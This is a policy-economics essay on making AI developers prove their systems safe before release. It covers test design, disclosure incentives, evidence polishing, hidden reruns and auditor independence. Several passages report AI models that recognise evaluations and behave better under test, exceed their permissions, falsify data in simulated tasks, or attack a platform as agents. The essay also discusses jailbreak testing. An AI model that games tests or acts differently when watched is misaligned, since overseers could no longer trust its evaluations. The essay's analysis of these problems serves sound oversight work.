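The argument fails if the system could have done the tasks with more help. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to train the system on the tasks, for example with human demonstrations, and to show that this training reliably brings out its abilities. Failure after such training is strong evidence that the system lacks the ability. The developer also has to show that its red team is about as good as real attackers at finding dangerous strategies. This is difficult because users may together spend far more effort bypassing a system's safeguards than the testers did.

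In the running example, a developer that needs 90% confidence would choose testers who find the problem in five out of six unsafe systems. If the verifier added a second team that was just as thorough and worked independently, and released only the systems that passed both, one unsafe system in 36 would get through. A system that passed both would be 98% likely to be safe, and the average result for society would rise from 0 with either team alone to 0.5 with both.

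A second testing team adds much less if it uses the same prompts and tools as the developer's team, because the two will tend to miss the same abilities. A developer that expects a second team can also make its own test easier, because the two tests only have to meet the verifier's standard together. To prevent this, the verifier would have to set a fixed standard for each test or keep the developer from adjusting its own.

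### Choosing not to know

Even a weak test produces some evidence, and a developer would sometimes prefer to have none. If it has to disclose bad results, it can avoid having any to disclose by not running the test.

*The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite 1984, published 1985) studies this problem for sellers who can test their products. In the simplest case, testing is free. If sellers may keep quiet about the results, buyers will suspect that a silent seller is hiding bad results, which pushes sellers to test and publish what they find. If sellers must disclose every result, silence means only that a seller hasn't tested, so a duty to disclose can leave buyers with less information.

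When testing costs money, a seller's silence is harder to interpret, because the seller might have decided that the test was too expensive. *Test Design*, by DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, gives the example of a doctoral student who submits a paper to a journal before looking for a job. She tells employers if the journal responds well and says nothing if it rejects the paper. When she says nothing, employers can't tell whether the journal rejected the paper, is still reviewing it, or never received it. *Test Design* also points out that a firm testing a prototype can choose a very simple test, which will probably produce a result but may not reveal much about quality.

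*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models how disclosure rules affect the amount of testing. An example with invented numbers illustrates the model. A product costs nothing to make, and a million customers value it at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $100. It is equally likely to be harmless or to cause each customer $40 of harm. The firm can earn $25 million if customers know the product is harmless, $9 million if they know it is harmful, and $16 million if they know only the average harm.

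If the firm must disclose the result, testing brings an average of $17 million, which is $1 million more than not testing. If disclosure is optional, the firm announces a good result and hides a bad one. Testing then brings an extra $9 million half the time and otherwise changes nothing, so it is worth an average of $4.5 million, or more if customers become suspicious of silence. If the test costs $3 million, the firm would run it only if it were allowed to hide the result.

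Economists disagree about whether disclosure should be mandatory or voluntary. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finds that sellers who may withhold information spend more on investigation than is best for society, and he favours mandatory disclosure for them. His later work with Polinsky finds that either rule can be better, because mandatory disclosure makes better use of the information firms have but leads them to collect less of it. Bar-Gill and Porat (2020), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, add that mandatory disclosure no longer gives the ideal result if sellers know more than buyers about what they are selling before they investigate, as AI developers usually do.

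An AI developer facing a yes-or-no release decision has a stronger incentive to stay ignorant than a firm whose sales rise and fall gradually. Suppose a developer expects $500 million from a release and has to disclose any test results. If release is the default, a fully informative test would lower its chance of release from 100% to 60%, at an expected cost of $200 million, so it wouldn't run the test even if the test were free. If blocking is the default, the same test would raise its chance of release from 0 to 60%, which is worth $300 million. One of the best arguments for requiring proof of safety is that a developer that can't release a system without evidence no longer benefits from ignorance.

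California's SB 53 lets developers release models by default but requires disclosure. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and others, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while letting government bodies check what they say. The law is meant to produce more evidence about AI risks for future policy, but models of disclosure predict that it also gives companies some reason to test less, because they choose what to look for and must report what they find. How much this matters depends on whether the state notices missing tests. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the authorities can at least sometimes find out whether a firm has information to disclose.

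Blocking release by default doesn't entirely remove the incentive to avoid testing. After a system has passed the required test, another test can only put its release at risk. In the running example, 20 of the 200 systems that pass are unsafe, and the developer has no reason to find out which. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a designer who has chosen its best test never wants more information afterwards, whatever the result. A developer would therefore stop investigating once it had enough evidence for release, and would learn little about risks that the requirement didn't cover.

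### What AI developers test now

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reviews the tests that AI companies choose. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded the evidence. For risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed.

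The companies largely choose which dangers to look for. One of the experts criticised the definition of dangerous capabilities as too narrow and found no discussion of how companies had selected the risks. Meta ran more tests than before but left out manipulation. xAI had no data on whether its systems could do AI research and, according to the experts, made only weak attempts to draw out its models' capabilities. The three leading companies did better at this, testing versions of their models that don't refuse requests and giving them additional software to work with.

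None of the nine companies had run human uplift trials on their flagship models in the index. In such a trial, researchers give some people access to the AI system and compare how well they do on a dangerous task, or a harmless substitute, with people who don't have it. This directly measures how much the system helps, which developers usually have to infer from proxy tasks when they make a safety case. Developers who avoided informative tests would be expected to skip these trials, but the trials are also slow and expensive, and the index doesn't show which explanation is right.

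Almost no company had independent experts review its safety evaluations. Some let outsiders test models before release, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay their external testers, and other companies disclosed little about whether testers were free to publish. Payment doesn't necessarily corrupt a result. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention tobacco companies that commissioned outside studies on the health effects of smoking. The companies would have found it hard to suppress or distort the findings, but they could limit how precise the studies were. Similarly, an outside tester can report honestly on an AI safety test that is too short or too narrow to find much.

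A test can also come too late. OpenAI disclosed that external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. It was the only company to say how its external tests related to internal use, so the others may have done better or worse.

Companies often don't report what test result would have stopped a release. The Future of Life Institute finds that their safety frameworks rarely contain numerical thresholds, a weakness it also noted in earlier reports. Without a threshold, a developer can run the test and then decide whether the result is acceptable.

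These findings fit the prediction that developers choose weaker tests than a verifier would want. But the simplest version of the model predicts no testing at all when companies can release systems without proving them safe, and the leading companies do a good deal. They may want to protect their reputations, reassure customers or prepare for stricter laws, and many of their staff worry about the risks. The index relies mainly on public documents, plus survey answers from five of the companies, so it may count an unpublished test as missing. It also can't show how these companies would behave if they needed the verifier's approval to release anything.

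### How the scoring rule changes the result

Even when the questions are fixed, the scoring rule can determine whether a system passes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 AI models 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related versions, so the researchers could check whether a model that answers one version correctly can also answer the others.

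The five best models answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. All five scored 100% when one correct answer in four attempts was enough. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related versions of a question, their average fell to 86%, with individual scores from about 81% to 92%. Across all 18 models, the gap between scores under the most lenient and strictest rules ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

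If a regulator required a score of 90%, all five of the best models would pass on a single try. Under the consistency rule, the best would still pass, but at least one of the same five would fail. A developer that could choose the rule after seeing the scores would have an easy way to pass.

The right scoring rule depends on what the test is for. If a system refuses a dangerous request 97% of the time and its refusals are independent, someone who asks 50 times has a 78% chance of getting an answer, so a verifier should test whether it refuses consistently. For tests of dangerous abilities, the verifier should count a single success. A system that completes a step in a cyberattack on 10% of tries has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, again assuming independence. The single-try average makes both systems look safer than they would be against a persistent attacker, so a developer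 seeking release would prefer it.

The choice of questions also affects the results. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got it wrong at least once in four tries. This makes the exam good at finding weaknesses, but its scores don't show how often models fail on ordinary questions. A developer that wanted a flattering result could keep only the questions its system had already answered correctly.

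A rival's model came first on Google's exam, as Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. Google didn't design the exam to favour its own models, which shows that companies can design demanding tests and publish unfavourable results. But no release depended on this exam, and developers have an incentive to choose an easy test when they need to pass it.

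### Could the verifier set the tests?

One reply is that the verifier shouldn't let developers choose the tests. It could make them register each test in advance, or specify the tests itself.

Drug regulation already uses registration. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that companies must submit the design of a drug trial to the US Food and Drug Administration beforehand, and that departing from the design makes the study invalid. An AI developer could have to file its tasks, elicitation methods, scoring rule and pass mark before testing began. It could then no longer pick the rule that suited its scores, and it would find it harder to repeat a test in secret until the system passed.

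Registration also makes it harder for developers to benefit from hiding results. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their conclusions still hold if the designer of a test can conceal what it finds, as long as the decision-maker knows which test it ran and can verify anything it reports. A developer that registers a test but doesn't report the outcome will look as if its system failed.

But registration doesn't stop a developer from choosing a weak test. In the persuasion model, the developer already announces its design and reports the test result truthfully, and the average result for society is still 0. To do better, the verifier would also need the power to reject a design. In the running example, rejecting any test with a false-pass rate above about 3% would have the same effect as a 98% standard. This rule might also be easier to stick to, because the verifier would reject a design before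 anyone had seen a promising result, and the developer could come back with a better test.

The verifier would then need to know the false-pass rate. It could estimate this rate by running the test on systems that researchers have deliberately made dangerous. If the test catches all 17 of 17 such systems, the verifier can be 95% confident that the false-pass rate is below one in six. To be equally confident that the rate is below 3%, the verifier would need the test to catch all of about 100 systems. Even then, the estimate is reliable only to the extent that these systems resemble a real system that turns out to be dangerous.

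A verifier that specified the tests could in principle choose the fully informative one and get 0.6. Polinsky and Shavell accept that a government that could perfectly regulate what firms find out should also make them disclose everything, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. American product rules give some support for that doubt. Bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider, but they don't have to test them for a heavier one or test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame for 30 minutes, but they don't have to test it for longer or check whether the smoke is toxic.

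AI regulators would probably leave larger gaps than bicycle regulators, because AI systems change faster and their most serious failures haven't happened yet. Unlike an official writing a general rule, developers also know where their own systems behave strangely. If the verifier publishes the full test, developers can train their systems to pass it. Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of their questions, and a verifier could likewise keep most of its tests secret. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the tests are any good, and developers may object to failing a test they can't see.

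Clymer and colleagues propose that regulators publish flexible guidelines on how they will judge safety cases, and turn the guidelines into fixed standards where appropriate. Regulators would also review a "risk case" alongside each safety case, arguing that the system is dangerous. The people writing the risk case would have a reason to choose the tests most likely to reveal a danger, which would provide some of the opposition that Shin's arbitrator relies on. They would need enough money and access to run those tests.

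The verifier can remove most of the developer's advantage without designing every part of the tests. It could set the scoring rule, the highest acceptable false-pass rate and a minimum elicitation effort, and reserve the right to add its own tests. The developer would propose the tasks, since it knows the system best. This should work reasonably well for dangerous abilities that testers know how to measure, such as finding flaws in software. It would help much less with a system that might hide its motives, because nobody yet knows which test to require.

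## Would developers improve safety or only the evidence of it?

A developer decides both how much to spend on making a system safe and how to test it. Requiring proof of safety could increase that spending, because a safe system is more likely to be released. It could also divert money into making an unsafe system look safe. Which happens depends largely on how much it costs to get an unsafe system through the test.

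### Why the burden might not affect safety at all

In an appendix, Hay and Spier extend their model of a lawsuit by having the defendant choose whether to take care before any accident happens. They find that the burden of proof does not affect this choice if the legal standard of care is efficient, meaning that it requires only precautions that prevent more harm than they cost.

Some invented numbers illustrate the result. Suppose a careless defendant has a 40% chance of causing an accident, a careful one has a 10% chance, and an accident causes 100 in harm. Care then prevents 30 in expected harm, so it is worth taking if it costs less than 30. If the plaintiff has the burden of proof, a careless defendant expects to pay 0.4 × 100 = 40 and a careful one pays nothing, so a defendant takes care if it costs less than 40. If the defendant has the burden and evidence costs 5, a careful defendant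 expects to spend 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 on clearing himself, so he takes care if it costs less than 39.5. Both limits are above 30, so under either rule he takes care whenever it is worth taking.

Careless defendants lose whichever side bears the burden of proof, because both sides know what the evidence shows and can present it cheaply. Hay and Spier do not say how often this holds in real courts.

The same reasoning applies to AI if its assumptions hold there. Suppose a release is worth 100 to a developer and the evidence always shows whether a system is safe. An unsafe system then stays off the market no matter who has the burden of proof, so the developer would pay up to 100 to make its system safe, or slightly less if it also had to pay for the evidence.

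But an AI verifier usually knows less than the developer. Suppose a system is released unless the verifier finds it unsafe, and the verifier would discover the danger in only 30% of unsafe systems. An unsafe system would still be worth 70 to its developer, who would pay no more than 30 to make it safe. If the developer had to prove safety, and could do so only for a safe system, it would again pay nearly 100. So requiring proof can make systems safer when the verifier is poorly informed, provided that developers can't produce the same proof for an unsafe system.

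### Evidence that costs more to fake

Sanchirico (2001), in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, drops the assumption that evidence is always genuine and assumes that firms lie whenever lying benefits them. He argues that a regulator can still use their evidence, but that it gives a firm a reason to behave well only if it costs more to produce for a firm that has behaved badly. His article concerns courts and regulators in general, so the predictions about AI come from applying his argument to AI developers.

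In his example, complying with a regulation costs a firm $100,000. The regulator can't observe compliance, but it fines any firm that fails to present a certain kind of evidence. The table gives his four versions.

| Cost of evidence if the firm complied | Cost of evidence if it didn't | Fine for presenting none | Who would present it | What complying saves at the hearing | Does the firm comply? |
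|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $140,000 | $130,000 | Only a firm that complied | $110,000 | Yes |
| $50 | $50 | $130,000 | Any firm | $0 | No |
| $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $130,000 | No firm | $0 | No |
| $20,000 | $140,000 | $150,000 | Any firm | $120,000 | Yes |

In the first version, a firm that complied spends $20,000 on evidence, while one that didn't pays the $130,000 fine because false evidence would cost $140,000. Complying therefore saves a firm $110,000 at the hearing, which is more than compliance costs. When the evidence costs every firm $50, they all present it and none complies. Very expensive evidence also fails to encourage compliance if it costs every firm the same.

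In the last version, the fine is $150,000, so even a firm that broke the rule would find it worthwhile to fake the evidence, and the regulator could not tell from the evidence whether a firm had complied. The firm complies anyway, because faking would cost $120,000 more than telling the truth. Sanchirico concludes that a regulator can deter bad behaviour without identifying who behaved badly.

An AI verifier needs more than that, because it also decides which systems can be released. Suppose a release is worth $500 million, proving that a safe system is safe costs $10 million, and faking that proof for an unsafe system costs $200 million. A developer would save $190 million on proof by making its system safe, so it would fix any problem that cost less than that to fix. If the fix cost $300 million, the developer would fake the proof and release an unsafe system. To keep that system off the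 market, faking would have to cost more than the $500 million the release is worth.

A regulator can make faking more expensive by asking for several kinds of evidence. If each kind costs an honest firm $10,000 and a dishonest one $100,000, requiring two raises the difference from $90,000 to $180,000, but it also doubles the honest firm's bill. Sanchirico argues that regulators should therefore avoid evidence that is nearly impossible to fake if something cheaper is good enough. But he assumes the regulator knows what compliance costs, and so knows how large the difference has to be. Nobody knows what it would cost to make the most capable AI systems safe, which is a reason to require a larger difference.

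Developers could instead be punished for submitting false evidence, but Sanchirico argues that somebody would then have to prove that the evidence was false, which takes a second hearing with the same difficulties as the first. He also notes that American prosecutors seldom bring perjury charges, especially over civil cases. The threat of a later investigation can still help by making false evidence riskier to submit. It has much less effect on accurate evidence that makes a system look safer than it is.

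### What happens when polishing is cheap

Sanchirico's model works because good behaviour makes the evidence easier to produce. He contrasts it with earlier economic work on employees who have two tasks, only one of which the employer can see. Rewarding the visible task draws effort away from the other. For example, if a school rewards teachers for test scores, they teach test-taking instead of creativity. A developer that has to pass a safety test faces both incentives, because it can improve its chance of passing either by making the system safer or by *polishing* the evidence. Polishing here means any spending that improves the result without reducing the risk.

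The test discussed earlier passes every safe system and one in six unsafe ones. If release is worth 100 to the developer, a safe system is worth 100 and an unsafe one is worth about 17 (100 × 1/6). The developer will therefore spend up to about 83 on making its system safe.

Now suppose that spending 10 on polishing raises an unsafe system's chance of passing to two thirds. The unsafe system is then worth 67 − 10 = 57, so the developer will spend at most 43 on making it safe. If the safety work costs 60, the developer would have done it before but will now polish instead.

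More generally, let *V* be the value of a release, *q* an unsafe system's chance of passing, *q*′ its chance after polishing, and *c* the cost of polishing. The developer will spend up to *V*(1 − *q*) on safety if polishing isn't an option, and up to *V*(1 − *q*′) + *c* if it is worthwhile. Polishing is worthwhile if *c* is less than *V*(*q*′ − *q*), which is 50 in the example. Below that threshold, any increase in *c* raises the amount the developer is willing to spend on safety by the same amount. A verifier that can't tell polished evidence from genuine evidence could therefore still encourage spending on safety by making polishing more expensive.

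If developers can cheaply improve the evidence of safety without improving safety itself, the damage can be large. In the running example, 120 of 300 systems are unsafe. Suppose their developers know this and could fix them, at costs spread evenly between 0 and 100.

| | No polishing | Polishing costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe systems that developers fix | 100 | 52 |
| Unsafe systems released | about 3 | about 45 |
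| Safe systems released | 280 | 232 |
| Chance that a released system is safe | 99% | 84% |
| Average result for society | 0.83 | −0.59 |

Without polishing, the average result is 0.83, excluding what developers spend. That is better than the 0.6 that a perfect test could achieve with the original systems, because most of the benefit comes from systems that developers fix before submission. With polishing, the result is worse than if the verifier blocked everything. A verifier that needs 90% confidence and knew about the polishing would stop accepting the test, which would leave developers no reason to fix their systems.

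Still, requiring evidence that is cheap to polish creates a stronger incentive for safety work than requiring none. In this example, a developer that could release anything without evidence would gain nothing from safety work, whereas one facing the polished test would still spend up to 43 on it. The danger is that the verifier trusts the polished result as much as a genuine one.

Polishing and safety work are hard to separate. Training a system to refuse dangerous requests may make it safer in general, or may only teach it to refuse requests that resemble the test. There is evidence of the second pattern outside safety work. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The researchers trained models on a fixed budget and varied the share of training examples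 that came from the site. Raising it from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test designed to resemble the site, with limited benefits on other tasks.

A developer can check for this by testing its system on material unlike its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with a model released that September, describes such a test of whether the model would resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a system's refusals. Half the prompts in each fixed set came from an attacking AI that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. A developer that cared only about passing would have little reason to add those prompts, so a verifier would have to require them.

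### Testing until the system passes

A developer can also make its safety evidence look stronger without changing the system or falsifying a result. It can run a test several times in private and report only the passing run.

Suppose chance plays a part in whether testers find the danger in an unsafe system, and each run is independent. With a one-in-six false-pass rate, the probability that an unsafe system passes at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (5/6)ⁿ, or 0.60 after five runs. A verifier that sees one pass and doesn't know about the other runs will think the system is 90% likely to be safe. The correct probability is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.60), or about 71%.

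| Private runs | Chance that an unsafe system passes at least once | Chance that a system with a reported pass is safe | Most the developer would spend on safety | Average result if the verifier releases after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 90% | 83 | 0 |
| 2 | 31% | 83% | 69 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 60% | 71% | 40 | −1.55 |
| 10 | 84% | 64% | 16 | −2.42 |

The last column assumes that developers don't fix any systems, and the column before it assumes that extra runs are free. Hidden repetition displaces safety work in the same way that polishing does. After ten free runs, an unsafe system is so likely to pass that the developer would spend only 16 on making it safe.

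Repetition has the opposite effect if the developer has to report every run. Safe systems always pass in this example, so a single failure would prove that a system was unsafe, and only one unsafe system in 7,776 would pass all five runs. The verifier therefore needs to know how many times the developer ran the test. If it knew that there had been five runs but not their results, it could still keep the overall false-pass rate at one in six by requiring a test that an unsafe system has about a 3.6% chance of passing on each run.

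Chatbot Arena shows how AI companies use private testing when they can. According to Singh and colleagues, the site had an unstated policy that let some companies enter several versions of a model under false names and publish only the score they preferred. Before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025, Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard and 16 more on the image leaderboard. Google had ten on the main leaderboard between January and March. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

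To measure the benefit of this, they entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising, but a company that could choose which score to publish would have published the higher one. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models in between.

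The advantage grows with the number of entries, because the more noisy scores there are, the higher the best one tends to be. If chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 10 points, as the margins of error suggest, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high. Meta's versions presumably weren't identical, and Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so outsiders can't tell how much of Meta's advantage came from luck and how much from picking a better model.

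Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had complained to the site about how seldom its own model appeared. The site also measures users' preferences rather than safety. But the companies stood to gain only publicity, and a company that had to pass a test before selling its product would have a stronger reason to keep trying.

The researchers recommend that the site publish every score permanently and limit each company to a small number of private versions, such as three at a time. A safety verifier would find it harder to set such a limit, because developers should test unfinished systems often and fix what they find. Counting those early failures against the finished system would discourage useful testing. The verifier could instead ask for a complete log of tests and treat repeated runs of the final version differently from tests of earlier ones.

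The verifier could also run the test again itself. An unsafe system that passed by luck in one of five private runs has only a one-in-six chance of passing a fresh run, so about 10% of unsafe systems would pass both stages. A system that passed both would be 94% likely to be safe, compared with 90% after a single honest run. A fresh test removes the advantage of a lucky result, but it doesn't help if the developer has trained the system for that particular test. The verifier would also have to make sure it was testing the version the public would get, which Singh and colleagues say Chatbot Arena didn't guarantee.

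### Who chooses and pays the assessor

A verifier that can't run every test itself may rely on outside assessors. Developers who choose and pay their own assessors can pick lenient ones. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The plant hires and pays the auditor. The safeguards were strong on paper. The regulator could strip dishonest auditors of their licence, and no auditor could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 plants testing whether different incentives would make the reports more accurate.

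About half the plants kept the ordinary system. Towards the end of the second year, the researchers sent independent engineers to a sample of these plants to measure the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors. For particles in the air, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

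A plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300 at the time). This was less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors probably took none. Much like Sanchirico's $50 evidence, a favourable report cost a dirty plant no more than a clean one, so it gave the dirty plant no reason to pollute less.

For the other half of the plants, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

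- They assigned auditors at random, so a plant could no longer choose its own.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come only from recruiting better auditors.

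The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report. Like the developer in the polishing example, they put more effort into the real problem once false evidence was harder to get.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much of the effect came from taking the choice of auditor away from the plants. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Higher fees alone would leave room for side payments. If checks were the only change, auditors would still have a reason to be known as lenient, because plants would decide whom to hire. The package did not end false reporting. For airborne particles, 39% of the new readings still fell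 just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

The trial is directly relevant to Anthropic's draft bill, which would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. That condition rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but a developer could still hire a different evaluator next time, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient even when the fee is fixed. Having a public body assign the evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers would deal with both problems.

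Even an unpaid assessor may need a company's goodwill. In summer 2026 the nonprofit METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. In a footnote to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators write that they were aware they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. A legal right of access would reduce this pressure, because the assessor wouldn't need another invitation.

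The Gujarat audits had two advantages that AI verification lacks. Dozens of certified audit firms were available to assign, whereas few organisations can test the most capable AI systems. The engineers could also measure pollution directly and catch an auditor who reported the wrong number. Repeating an AI safety test would expose an assessor who invented the results, but it would not reveal a danger that the test itself misses.

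### Systems that recognise a test

Auditors in Gujarat scheduled their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly on the day and switch them off afterwards. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected the audit readings. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to do something similar. In 2015 American regulators announced that the cars' software could recognise an official emissions test and turn the pollution controls fully on. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but they did not show emissions on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

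Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI system may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. An honest developer can then end up with evidence that overstates its system's safety.

Tests of GPT-6 Astra show how hard it can be to tell whether safety has improved or only the evidence of it. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested a near-final version for deception and sabotage. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That looks like a very large improvement, but Apollo also found that the model often mentioned being under evaluation in the reasoning it writes before answering. It did so in 41.1% of samples, or 50.6% when set to reason for as long as possible. At the lower of these settings, the older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7%.

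According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model being aligned. Apollo's testing also lasted only three days. The news site Transformer points out that the true rate of recognition may be higher than the stated one, because GPT-6 Astra puts less of its thinking into words than earlier models do.

OpenAI's main result raises the same question. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A critic argues in the LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* that an unaligned model could still pass many of the published tests. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to say that observing no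 failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

Tests closer to ordinary use showed a smaller improvement. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks taken from its own staff's work, GPT-6 Astra got about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation and the other tests measure different kinds of behaviour, so the gap between their results doesn't prove that recognition inflated the larger improvements. It is still a reason for a verifier to give more weight to evidence from realistic tasks.

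A system that recognises a test can also look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra took malicious actions in simulated security exercises and often considered whether the exercise was a simulation. If it misbehaves only when it correctly judges that the exercise is simulated, the results are weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. The institute doesn't yet know how much recognising a simulation affects the model's behaviour. When a developer is seeking to release a system, though, it is more worrying if the system behaves better because it recognises the test.

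In the running example, suppose that half of all unsafe systems recognise the test and behave well throughout it, while the rest pass one time in six as before. The false-pass rate rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/6 ≈ 58%, and a system that passes is only 72% likely to be safe. That is about as bad as five hidden runs, even though the developer ran the test once and reported the result truthfully. Repeating the test works well against lucky passes but hardly helps here, because a system that recognises the test will pass every time. Five reported passes out of five raise the verifier's confidence only to 75%.

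Ordinary training could make the problem worse. A developer that finds misbehaviour in a test will usually retrain the system and test it again. If the misbehaviour disappears, the system may have become safer or may only have learned to recognise tests, and the score would be the same either way. Systems trained to score well can also try to work out how they are scored. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident seemed to be mainly doing this, not trying to steal the answers.

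A requirement for proof would give developers little reason to correct this kind of inflation. Building tests that a system can't distinguish from real use costs money, and better tests could only lower the chance of a pass. A developer could leave the problem alone without deceiving anyone. OpenAI did publish Apollo's doubts, but it didn't need a verifier's approval to release the model. If release had depended on those results, publishing the doubts might have prevented it.

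The verifier could respond by rejecting results from any test that the system often recognises. Developers of safe systems would then benefit from making their tests more realistic. In the example, if the share of unsafe systems that recognise the test fell from 50% to 10%, a system that passed would be 86% likely to be safe instead of 72%. But the main measure of recognition at present is how often a system mentions that it is being tested, so a developer could meet the verifier's limit by training the system to stop mentioning tests, without making it any less able to recognise them.

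## Can the rule deter developers whose systems are unsafe from applying?

In the running example, every developer submits its system. Real developers can choose not to apply, and one that knows its system is unsafe won't apply if the test costs more than a small chance of approval is worth. A verifier that could deter such developers would have far fewer unsafe systems to catch.

Statisticians study this problem as *principal-agent hypothesis testing*. The principal, such as a regulator, announces a test. The agent, such as a drug company, knows more about its product than the principal does and decides whether to pay for the test. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) sets out the version that most later papers extend. Bates and colleagues had drug approval in mind, so most of the AI figures below come from applying their model to a new case.

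### When an unsafe system is worth submitting

In the simplest example, a clinical trial costs a company $10 million. An ineffective drug passes 5% of the time and an effective one passes 80% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects a trial to bring in 0.05 × $100 million = $5 million, which is less than the trial costs, so it doesn't run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to bring in $50 million and runs the trial. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the drugs that pass would then be ineffective, although the test hasn't changed.

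An applicant that knows its product is bad will still apply if *q* × *V* is greater than *C*, where *q* is the false-pass rate, *V* is the value of approval and *C* is the cost of testing. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* derives the same condition for AI providers.

If testing an AI system costs $5 million and releasing it is worth $500 million, a developer that knows its system is unsafe can still expect to profit from applying if the false-pass rate is above 1%. None of the standards of proof considered earlier is strict enough to deter such a developer.

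| Standard the verifier commits to | False-pass rate | Expected profit from submitting an unsafe system |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16.7% | $78 million |
| 95% | 7.9% | $34 million |
| 98% | 3.1% | $10 million |
| 99% | 1.5% | $3 million |
| about 99.3% | 1% | 0 |

These standards assume that 60% of submitted systems are safe, but if developers could profit from a weakness in the test, they would submit more unsafe systems, including some they would otherwise have shelved. If only 10% of submitted systems were safe, a system that passed the test with a 3.1% false-pass rate would have a 78% chance of being safe, instead of 98%. Releasing it would then do more harm than good on average.

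If the false-pass rate is below 1%, developers who know their systems are unsafe don't apply, however many of them there are. The verifier therefore doesn't need to know what share of systems are unsafe.

The verifier can also make failure more expensive by requiring a deposit that applicants get back only if their systems pass. A deposit of just over $94 million would deter developers of unsafe systems even with the 16.7% false-pass rate, because they would lose it five times out of six. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* mentions contracts of this general kind, in which a developer's penalty depends on the evidence. However, if safe systems sometimes failed, such a large deposit would deter their developers too.

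### Evidence from drug trials

Bates and colleagues estimated whether American drug rules ever make it profitable to test a placebo. They assumed that the final trials cost $50 million in total and simplified the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) into three routes to approval.

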